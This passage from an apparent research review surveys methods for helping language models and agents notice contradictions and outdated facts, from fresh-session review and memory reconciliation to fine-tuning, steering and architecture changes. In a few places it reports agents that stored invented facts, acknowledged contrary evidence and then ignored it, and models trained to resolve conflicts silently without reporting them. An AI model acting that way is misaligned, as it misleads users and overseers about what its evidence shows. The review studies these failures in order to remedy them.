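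Adding "Wait" after a model's statement makes a correction more likely, but it doesn't make the model recheck the evidence. The method needs no training and adds only the tokens of the correction. However, the developer must be able to write inside the model's own turn, which most closed commercial models don't allow. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows which statements are wrong, so a developer would have to add "Wait" after correct statements too. Because the word usually introduces an objection, it may lead the model to change some of them.

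### Reviewing the work in a fresh session

Another approach is to give the finished work to a new session of the same model, which hasn't read the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, one of which was an internal contradiction. The reviews had these results:

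| | F1, all errors | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, document only | 28.6% | 37% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 35% |
| Fresh session, document and original request | 23.8% | 31% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 31% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session clearly beat all three alternatives. The second version withdraws much of that claim. It excludes one run of the single same-session review because its records may not be unedited model output, and it averages over the remaining runs instead of testing only the first. The fresh session still beats a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review is no longer statistically significant. The comparison is also flawed because the fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean.

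A fresh review uses about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more for the session that did the work. It uses fewer because it leaves out the conversation, but this is also the method's main weakness. A fresh session that is given only the bakery's roster may detect that two people have the same shift, but it can't detect that the van now comes on Fridays unless the developer also includes the supplier's messages.

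The author also had fresh sessions review the paper. One found 15 errors in a draft, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the results tables. Another found ten wrong or missing references that the first had overlooked. The first published version still contained the claim that the methods ranked in the same order in all three runs, although the fresh-session method ranked first in only one.

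A reviewer in a fresh session still starts from the finished answer and may accept it. A stricter procedure would give the new session only the question and the evidence, have it work out its own answer, and compare the two answers. This would require doing the task twice.

### Trimming the history

Models tend to make more errors when their context already contains many of their own, so removing old turns should help. Sinha and colleagues tried this on their running-sum task with Gemma3-12B, keeping only the most recent turns in the context. The model worked reliably for longer when they kept fewer turns.

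Trimming can prevent new errors, but it also removes evidence of old ones. It suits the running sum unusually well, because each step needs only the previous total, the new word and the dictionary. Even there, a wrong total in the latest turn remains after trimming, while the earlier words needed to detect it are gone. At the bakery, trimming could delete the email about Fridays and leave the roster that conflicts with it.

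Removing the written reasoning from earlier turns can also have side effects. When Sinha and colleagues did this but kept the answers, models that had been reasoning only because of an instruction in the prompt stopped reasoning altogether, apparently because they were imitating the bare answers.

### Asking the model to verify every step

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check the previous total before adding each new number, and to recalculate the whole sum first if necessary. The Gemma3 models' accuracy improved at first. But the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it did without the checks. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. They often overthought the check and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

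The work of recalculating a total grows quickly with the length of the task. A model that recalculates the full sum at each of 100 turns performs 5,050 additions instead of 100, and each one could introduce an error. Checking the total every ten turns would take 550 extra additions, but a mistake could then go unnoticed for up to nine turns.

Taking several answers and choosing the most common one is no substitute for written reasoning. When Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3-12B, using about as many tokens as written reasoning would need, accuracy improved only slightly. All the answers came from the same history, so errors in that history could influence every answer.

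### Reconciling notes when new evidence arrives

A program can change earlier notes in a memory store, whereas later messages in a transformer's context can't change the hidden states of earlier ones. CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built alongside *STALE*, uses this ability to settle conflicts as it saves each conversation.

CUPMEM sorts notes into ten areas of a user's life, such as "health and mobility" or "routine and transport", and each area has several slots. Some slots normally hold one current value, such as how the user gets to work, while others can hold several, such as lasting preferences. Suppose the store contains a note that the user cycles to work, and the user then mentions a broken leg.

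The first step updates the area that the message is about. CUPMEM extracts the injury, assigns it to the slot for current health, and compares it with existing notes in that slot and area. It can then add a note, refine or replace an old one, or do nothing. Here it adds the injury. The cycling note is in a different area, so this step doesn't change it.

The second step looks for knock-on effects. A model predicts which other areas the change might affect, and CUPMEM collects the notes to examine:

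notes to examine = notes in areas the message touches ∪ notes in areas it may affect ∪ a few notes from a search of the whole store

The symbol ∪ means that a note qualifies if it belongs to any of the three groups. A broken leg may affect transport, so the cycling note qualifies even though it shares no words with the message. Another model call then decides whether each old note still holds, is out of date, has a replacement, or is no longer safe to rely on. The user hasn't said how they will travel now, so the sensible decision is to stop relying on the cycling note and mark the current way of commuting as unknown. CUPMEM archives outdated notes instead of deleting them.

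The third step controls what the model can use when it answers. If the user asks for a scenic cycling route to the office, CUPMEM first identifies the assumption that the user can cycle. It then checks this assumption against the status of the notes and blocks it. The model must answer from notes that are still active, including the one about the leg.

All the CUPMEM results come from GPT-4o-mini, the same model as in the second column below:

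| | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute: direct | 30% | 91% | 92% |
| Same attribute: loaded | 0% | 78% | 30% |
| Same attribute: practical | 11% | 32% | 71% |
| Knock-on: direct | 9.5% | 89% | 69% |
| Knock-on: loaded | 0% | 75% | 14% |
| Knock-on: practical | 1.5% | 43% | 55% |
| Overall | 8.7% | 68.0% | 55.2% |

A memory store doesn't explain the improvement by itself, since four other memory systems with the same model scored between 5.1% and 8.3% overall, slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone. CUPMEM also nearly closes the gap between same-attribute and knock-on conflicts, which suggests that the search for affected areas works.

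CUPMEM's weak results are on practical questions, which ask for help without mentioning the old belief. Unlike a loaded question, a request to plan the week's commute doesn't name the assumption that CUPMEM has to block. Marking the old value as unknown may also leave GPT-4o-mini with too little information to make a plan, and the judge fails answers that are too vague. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on these questions without any memory system. Testing CUPMEM with a stronger model would show how much of the remaining weakness comes from GPT-4o-mini.

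Chao and colleagues designed both the test and the remedy. They fixed CUPMEM's areas and slots before the evaluation, without deriving them from the benchmark's topics, which reduces the risk that they fitted the system to the test. A more serious problem is that every question in *STALE* concerns a belief that has become outdated, so a system that discarded old notes too readily would lose no points. The test needs matching cases in which the old belief still holds, such as when a cyclist mentions a toothache. Chao and colleagues warn that wrong updates could make an assistant overrule a user's valid preferences.

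CUPMEM also has to extract facts, predict their effects and judge old notes in advance, after every conversation, even if nobody ever asks about it. This is worthwhile for an assistant that answers many questions from the same notes, but less so for one that answers a single question and then discards them.

### Fixed rules for choosing the newest fact

For many facts, a program can choose the current version without using a model. The program stores each note with a date and a label for the fact recorded, then gives the model only the newest note with a given label. This filtering takes almost no computation. Murshed's results support filtering rather than just sorting notes by date, because an old version left in the context could still mislead the model.

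This filter relies on correct dates. It would always fail when a note had a false later date, and the larger models that Hu and Ramachandran tested often failed on such notes too. The program must also recognise when two notes record the same fact. It can replace "Tuesday" with "Friday" in a field for the delivery day, but a note about a broken leg doesn't give a new value for the commute, so the program would keep the note about cycling.

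The rule can also delete a disagreement that matters, such as the one between the written insurance policy and the verbal exception. Fixed rules work best for facts that have one value at a time and a reliable source, such as a price or an address. In those cases the model no longer has to detect the conflict.

### Checkers that compare every likely pair

An organisation's policies are usually too long for a model to compare every clause with every other in one reading. In the local government's collection, for example, 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs. Sami and colleagues therefore built CLASH as a two-stage pipeline. The first stage narrows down the pairs, and the second judges each remaining pair on its own.

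CLASH first adds a sentence to each clause explaining what the clause does and whom it covers. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" means little by itself, so a model might add that the clause is about requests for vacation leave. With these additions, the search ranked a correct clause in its top 20 results for 98% of the contradictions planted in the university's regulations, up from 74%.

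A model then writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one. For "Supplier delivers on Tuesdays", it might write "Supplier delivers only on Fridays". CLASH ranks each possible match *x* for clause *c* by combining its similarity to the real clause with its similarity to the imaginary one, *h*(*c*):

score(*x*) = ½ similarity(*c*, *x*) + ½ similarity(*h*(*c*), *x*)

CLASH keeps the 25 best matches for each clause, which leaves about 31,000 different pairs in the local government's collection. GPT-5 mini screens these pairs and keeps 490, including 92 of the 100 planted contradictions. GPT-5.1 then judges each remaining pair alongside its neighbouring clauses. It confirmed 76 contradictions in this setting. With ten requests running at once, this stage took 73 seconds.

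Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick detected contradictions within a single policy much better as the final judges in the CLASH pipeline (F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.81) than when given each policy in full (0.20 to 0.23). In CLASH, the model answers a narrow question about each pair of clauses instead of having to decide which clauses to compare.

In the second stage, an agent that could search for further evidence reached an F1 of at most 0.69 on the local government's policies, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.1 with only the neighbouring clauses. Sami and colleagues suggest that the agent found unrelated reasons in the extra text to explain conflicts away. Detailed guidance on each kind of contradiction raised the F1 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.11 to 0.53, but slightly lowered GPT-5.1's.

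CLASH compares statements in pairs, so it can't find a contradiction that appears only when three clauses combine. Its search may also never pair two statements on apparently unrelated subjects, such as cycling and basketball. Some hybrid systems use formal logic for part of the work. A logic program can check any number of statements together, but only after they have been translated correctly into logic. Sami and colleagues cite ALICE, a 2024 system for software requirements that combines logic with a language model, and report that explicit constraints on the reasoning worked better than an open prompt.

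### Independent judges and recorded evidence

For agents, the closest equivalent is a separate judge that reads the evidence an agent has ignored. Wang and colleagues had their annotator, Claude, decide which safeguards could have seen and reached the error in each of 95 failed runs. Several safeguards could apply to the same run:

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge reading unused evidence | 74% |
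| Task requirements fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |

Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the percentages describe opportunities to prevent failures, not failures prevented. A judge can miss a contradiction even when it is given both statements, as GPT-5.1 did with some of the planted policy conflicts. The judge also has to read the original observations, because if it sees only the agent's summary, it may miss whatever the agent left out.

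Returning the agent to an earlier state is less promising. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have made the same error again.

Recording sources was most often the most direct remedy, mainly because many of the errors were invented facts. Wang and colleagues propose that an agent may not store a claim without a source. If the bakery's agent tried to save "12 sacks of rye flour left", it would have to cite the delivery records, which imply that 2 are left. A program could also require each hypothesis to be stored with the evidence for and against it.

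Such a record makes a contradiction easier to find, but the agent can still fill it in and carry on, just as some agents in the failed runs acknowledged contrary evidence and then ignored it. To make the agent reconsider, the program would have to withhold the next action until something other than the agent had checked that the agent had dealt with each item of contrary evidence.

### How much the surrounding program matters

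*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* offers much less support for remedies like these. A scaffold is the program that surrounds a model, calls its tools and feeds back the results. Ríos-García and colleagues tested three models with two scaffolds each and estimated how much several factors contributed to differences in success. Of the variation their statistical model could explain, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix how agents handle evidence.

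The 1.5% applies to the two scaffolds compared, which were very similar. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text. In the other, it makes the calls through a structured interface. Everything else was the same, and neither scaffold included a separate judge, a store that reconciles its notes or a rule about unused evidence. The three models, by contrast, differed widely in ability. Because the scaffolds differed so little, they couldn't explain much of the variation in results, even if larger differences between scaffolds might.

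In a second experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of an earlier run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, and let them continue from there. In routine work such as training a model to predict material properties, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate above normal. Steps from failed runs had little effect.

When agents had to identify an unknown molecule or the ions in a solution, giving them the first steps of a successful run didn't help unless only the last one or two steps were left. With or without those first steps, the chance that four to six independent attempts would all succeed fell to about 5% or less.

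This is good evidence that showing an agent sound reasoning doesn't make it continue to reason that way. It is weaker evidence about procedures that control what the agent may do next. An injected run adds text to the context, but the agent is free to ignore it, just as it can ignore an instruction to check. CUPMEM raised a weak model's score almost eightfold by taking away some of that freedom, although on a test whose conflicts its designers had defined. Nobody has yet run the scientific tasks with a scaffold that blocks a final answer while a result in the agent's records contradicts it.

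## Changes to training, activations and architecture

A developer who controls a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can try to change how the model itself handles evidence. They can train it further, shift its hidden states while it runs, or design the next model differently. Most of the research is on training, and nearly all of it uses small open-weight models.

### Fine-tuning on withdrawn evidence

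Park and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models from their support-withdrawal study using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each training set had 500 examples (1,000 for candidate selection). The answer should change after the withdrawal in half of the examples and stay the same in the rest. The models learned to give only the answer, without reasoning.

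The table gives average accuracy on new problems, after training on the same task and after training only on candidate selection:

| | Should stay: untrained | Same task | Candidate selection | Should change: untrained | Same task | Candidate selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 55% | 99% | – | 91% | 100% | – |
| bAbI | 68% | 100% | 74% | 55% | 100% | 60% |
| FOLIO | 21% | 57% | 27% | 94% | 96% | 90% |
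| ProofWriter | 24% | 77% | 26% | 49% | 82% | 51% |

Training models on the task they were tested on raised accuracy on the "should stay" cases by 31.5 to 53.2 points. Training on candidate selection raised that accuracy by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three tasks, and the effect varied by model. On FOLIO, Gemma-3-4B gained 23.4 points, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.8. Training Qwen3-4B on one of the other tasks cut its accuracy on FOLIO's "should change" cases from 91% to 52%.

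The models had evidently learned to compare all three candidates' scores after a withdrawal, but this seldom helped them with a different kind of problem. The ProofWriter gains are the best sign that the models do more than react to a withdrawal, because that alone wouldn't let them do well on both versions of each problem. Both versions withdraw three statements, with the same mix of facts and rules, and the conclusion stands only if one complete line of support survives. But Park and colleagues caution that higher accuracy does not establish how the models reach their answers.

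### Rewarding the right set of beliefs

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* to train models to track which hypotheses the evidence still allows.

In one of the two tasks, the model has a list of possible rules about triples of numbers. Suppose the list contains "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10". If the triple 9, 3, 2 is labelled "yes", only the sum rule fits. If a later message corrects the label to "no", only the ascending rule fits. The other task works the same way, with possible faults in an electrical circuit instead of rules and instrument readings instead of labelled triples.

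After each message, the model lists the hypotheses that remain. Its reward is the number of hypotheses that appear in both its list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. A model that lists the two correct hypotheses and two wrong ones scores 2/4.

These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B. A case counts as a failure if the model gets it wrong in any of three attempts:

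| | Untrained | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: keeping a belief | 47% | 6% | 31% |
| Rules: updating after a correction | 60% | 8% | 34% |
| Rules: ignoring irrelevant text | 84% | 19% | 42% |
| Circuits: keeping a belief | 43% | 20% | 12% |
| Circuits: updating after a correction | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Circuits: ignoring irrelevant text | 95% | 35% | 16% |

Training on either task helped with the other, although less than training on the task itself. The models also got better at ignoring irrelevant text, which never appeared in training. Their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Transfer was less consistent for Qwen2.5-7B, which still failed 74% of the updates in the rules task after training on circuits, down from 98%.

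The transfer is much better than with candidate selection, but the two tasks are also much more alike. Both give the model a fixed list of hypotheses, replace the old evidence with an explicit correction, and ask which hypotheses still hold. The bakery's agent has no list of beliefs to check when an invoice shows that the supplier has closed.

### Training on mistakes and corrections

Training can also shrink the self-correction blind spot. Tsui reduced it in Llama-3.1-8B by training the model on reasoning traces. DeepSeek had trained two Llama models on about 600,000 traces, which included corrections, and their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of similar Llama models without that training.

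Part of the 76.0% reduction in Tsui's experiment came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors. Its accuracy at correcting them on school mathematics fell from roughly 65% to 55.6% after training. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the remaining blind spot would have been about 45% instead of 35%.

Models trained to reason at length have almost no blind spot while they are reasoning. Qwen3-14B can run with reasoning on or off, using the same weights. When the error was in its own turn, its accuracy averaged 84.3% with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off. The model seems to have learned a way of working in training that it uses only in reasoning mode.

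Reasoning also protected Qwen3 models from self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation, and that earlier turns may have less influence because the system removes their reasoning. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided repeating the errors without noticing them. Avoiding repetition is enough to calculate the next step of a sum, but an agent that has ordered the wrong flour has to notice the mistake before it can cancel the order.

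In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on conversations that already contained mistakes. When the context contained errors, these models did 43–60% better than models trained the same way without the planted mistakes. They also improved on kinds of task that were not in the training data. In-context mistakes had lowered the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, but the training experiments used only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

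Training models on planted errors doesn't always teach them to correct their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models on examples of recognising and correcting them, without reinforcement learning. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks. When a model did catch its own error, it often went on to repeat it.

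The difference may lie in whose mistakes the model learns from. Tsui's traces came from reasoning models working on problems, so the corrections followed mistakes or doubts that arose naturally. With reinforcement learning, the model has to work out for itself how to correct a planted error. Training a model to copy someone else's corrections of artificial errors gives it no practice with natural mistakes or with finding corrections itself.

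Two other methods also rely on the model's own behaviour. In GASP (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*), one model learns both to corrupt a line of reasoning plausibly and to diagnose the damage and recover. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70–90% of errors in long conversations to the model's earlier replies. Its method gives the model the whole request at once, then uses the resulting answer as a reference when rewarding the answer at the end of a conversation.

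*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning at 191 points where a tool call had gone wrong. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original. Although a failed call is easier to notice than an outdated note, the trained model still didn't correct most failed calls in its next action.

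### Training an agent to update its notes

In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) trained a model to keep its own notes current. The model reads a series of conversations one at a time, rewrites a short set of notes after each, and finally answers a question from the notes alone. Even GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about changed facts fell from 92% with the full conversations to 77% with notes limited to 300 characters.

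Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 invented timelines in which a fact changes and the update is buried among unrelated conversations. Patel rewarded the model for answering with the current value. Its average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, and its accuracy on a separate set of more realistic conversations rose from 9.0% to 16.7%.

Patel describes this as closing the gap, which is too strong. The model improved from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78 in a single training run, and the gain would be significant on a standard test only if the trained model kept all seven of its original correct answers. The model had almost mastered the invented timelines but still got five out of six realistic questions wrong. It may also have learned to take better notes in general, because many of the errors Patel found in the untrained commercial models occurred when the relevant fact was missing from the notes.

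### Training on contradictions and consequences

A developer can also train a model to find contradictions. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, observed that models asked whether a document contradicts itself often give different answers across attempts, because their reasoning leaves out some of the contradictory sentences. They combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to improve detection. This trains models to find contradictions when asked, so it addresses their ability to find them more than their tendency to look for them unprompted.

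The earlier *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) targets consistency directly. It aims for a model that does not assign high probability to incompatible statements, and that assigns high probability to whatever follows from a statement it already rates as probable. The method starts from seed documents, which can include the model's own text. The model writes statements that each document implies or contradicts, and these provide material for training. For example, it derives the claim that the UK is famous for country music from the false seed statement that country music originated there.

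To notice an implicit conflict, a model has to work out the consequences of what it reads. But deductive closure training has the model work out consequences during training and stores the results in the weights. In the bakery example, this would mean retraining the model whenever an email arrived. The model would not necessarily work out the consequences of an email it had read but not been trained on.

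### Shifting the hidden states

Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues used it to counteract the pull of the first piece of evidence:

1. They set aside 20% of their test items. For each one, they recorded the hidden state at the last token when the model read all the evidence together, *c*, and when it read each piece alone.
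2. They averaged the states for the single pieces to get a neutral midpoint, *μ*, and then averaged *c* and *μ* over all these items. The direction from the average *c* to the average *μ*, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction *u*. They calculated one for each layer.
3. On the remaining items, they added *u* to the hidden state at every step of the answer.

If a model reads the Tuesday note first and then the Friday email, *c* will tend to lie closer to the state for the note alone, and adding *u* should push it back towards the middle. The results for the two models they steered were:

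| | Llama-3.1-8B | With steering | GPT-OSS-20B | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: inferential | 24.8% | 37.0% | 35.7% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy: misinformation | 27.5% | 35.4% | 51.8% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy: temporal | 19.5% | 38.7% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Imbalance: ambiguity | 41.5 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 28.8 |
| Imbalance: granularity | 34.4 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| Imbalance: perspective | 36.9 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 32.0 |

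The imbalance score is 0 when a summary draws equally on every piece of evidence and 100 when it draws on only one. Steering improved every result except GPT-OSS-20B's balance on granularity conflicts.

The gains don't all come from correcting the bias towards the first piece. Yang and colleagues also tried a steering direction that only makes the model rely more on its context, and it achieved between about half and four-fifths of Llama's gains in accuracy. Neither measure covers whether the model mentions the conflict, so a steered model could choose the right answer more often and still not point out the contradiction.

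When Park and colleagues steered models along directions derived from instructions to reassess the evidence, accuracy improved at some layers both when the answer should stay the same and when it should change. At other layers, accuracy improved in one kind of case and fell in the other. The best layer was the same for both kinds of case in Qwen3-14B but not in Gemma-3-12B. They tested this only on training data, so it is unclear whether a layer chosen this way would work on new problems. Xu and colleagues report a clearer benefit from steering, which reduced failures by 46.1% across their two tasks, compared with an average of 70.9% for reinforcement learning.

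Tsui steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the state it is in when an error comes from the user. Accuracy rose as the steering got stronger, but only up to a point. With stronger steering still, accuracy on trivial questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%, and the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting itself, as if its own answer had come from someone else.

### Attention over three tokens

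In third-order attention, which solves the Match3 problem in a single layer, each score depends on three tokens instead of two. Token *i* supplies a query *q*, and tokens *j* and *k* each supply a key, *a* and *b*:

score(*i*, *j*, *k*) = Σᵣ *q*ᵢ(*r*) *a*ⱼ(*r*) *b*ₖ(*r*)

The sum is over the positions *r* in the three lists of numbers. At "Anna is not in Bergen", such a head could give a high score to the pair "Anna is in Oslo or Bergen" and "Anna is not in Oslo", provided earlier layers had gathered the meaning of each statement.

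The obstacle to third-order attention is the amount of computation it needs. Serret and colleagues already call the computation for comparing pairs a bottleneck for long inputs, and third-order attention needs *N* times as many scores for *N* tokens. That means 8 billion scores instead of 4 million for 2,000 tokens, and a million times as many as ordinary attention for a million tokens. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* proposes a variant whose computation grows more slowly than *N*³, but it still needs more than comparing pairs does.

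None of the contradiction tests described so far included a language model with third-order attention. Third-order attention would probably do little for the conflicts that agents miss most often, since these involve only two statements, like the Tuesday note and the Friday email. Much current work on attention tries to reduce the computation it needs. Some of the methods that Serret and colleagues review calculate only the few scores likely to be large, and approximate or skip the rest. Such a method could miss the link between the note and the email if it predicted a low score for that pair.

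### Looped models and position encoding

A looped, or recurrent-depth, model passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. This adds steps of computation without adding weights, though each loop takes about as much computation as the first pass through those layers. Some designs can use extra loops for harder problems. In principle, this suits contradictions that take several look-ups to detect. One loop could retrieve the fact that the rye flour comes from Hansen's, and the next could retrieve the fact that Hansen's has closed. Researchers have studied whether looped transformers can handle longer problems than those in their training data, but the tests of contradiction covered here don't compare looped models with ordinary ones.

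Looping would not remove the causal mask, so extra loops could not mark the January note as out of date.

Changing the position encoding could weaken a model's preference for nearby text and so make distant statements easier to connect. That alone is unlikely to remove position bias, since the U-shape in Chowdhury's untrained model did not depend on the position encoding. Reordering the evidence doesn't remove the bias either, as Yang and colleagues found that the first piece still dominated after random reordering. No experiment described here has changed only the position encoding and then measured how many contradictions a model notices.

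The only suggestive evidence from a real model concerns long tasks in general, not contradictions specifically. Qwen3-Next combines standard attention with Gated DeltaNet, a different mechanism for carrying information along a text. Sinha and colleagues found that it could add up more numbers in a single turn than some larger models that use only standard attention. Those models also differ from Qwen3-Next in their training, so the architecture may not be the reason.

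### What carries over to new problems

Training on planted conflicts seems to teach models a procedure that works on new content but depends heavily on the form of the task. Models that learned to track rules could also track circuit faults, which requires the same procedure. Models that learned to compare candidates' scores gained little on logic problems. Qwen2.5-3B learned to handle updates in invented timelines but failed most questions about realistic conversations, where people rarely announce that a fact has changed.

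Training on written reasoning may carry over more widely. Tsui's mostly non-mathematical traces helped Llama correct mathematical errors. A model can use a written check on any subject, whereas a model trained to give bare answers has to do all the checking in its hidden states. But nobody has compared the two approaches on the same conflicts. Qwen3-14B also lost most of the benefit when its reasoning mode was off.

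Another limit is that Nam and colleagues, Patel, and Xu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers, so a model could earn the full reward without mentioning a contradiction in its context. Such training may make models more accurate at silently resolving contradictions without making them do so less often. To teach the bakery's agent to report the conflict between the note and the email, a developer would have to reward it for doing so.

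### Needless alarms and needless retractions

A model rewarded for every contradiction it reports will learn to report too many unless training also penalizes false alarms, and a model rewarded for every retraction will likewise retract too often. Park and colleagues and Xu and colleagues guard against this by including cases in which the model should keep its answer. Every problem in Tsui's test contains an error, so the test can't show whether training on corrections also makes a model abandon correct answers.

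Even training data that includes consistent cases can teach a model to report too many contradictions, if contradictions are far more common in training than in use. Suppose half the training examples contain a contradiction, and a certain clue is three times as likely to appear in those as in the others. A training example with the clue then has a 75% chance of containing a contradiction, so reporting one is sensible. But if only 3.3% of the facts the model later reads contradict something, as in the estimate for Wikipedia, a fact with the same clue has only about a 9% chance of doing so. A model that still reported a contradiction whenever the clue appeared would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

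A developer can reduce this risk by using a realistic share of contradictions in training or by penalising false alarms more heavily. The right penalty depends on the job. An unnecessary question about a delivery day takes up a minute of the supplier's time, but an agent that drops a correct note about a patient's allergy could do more harm than one that never checks its notes.
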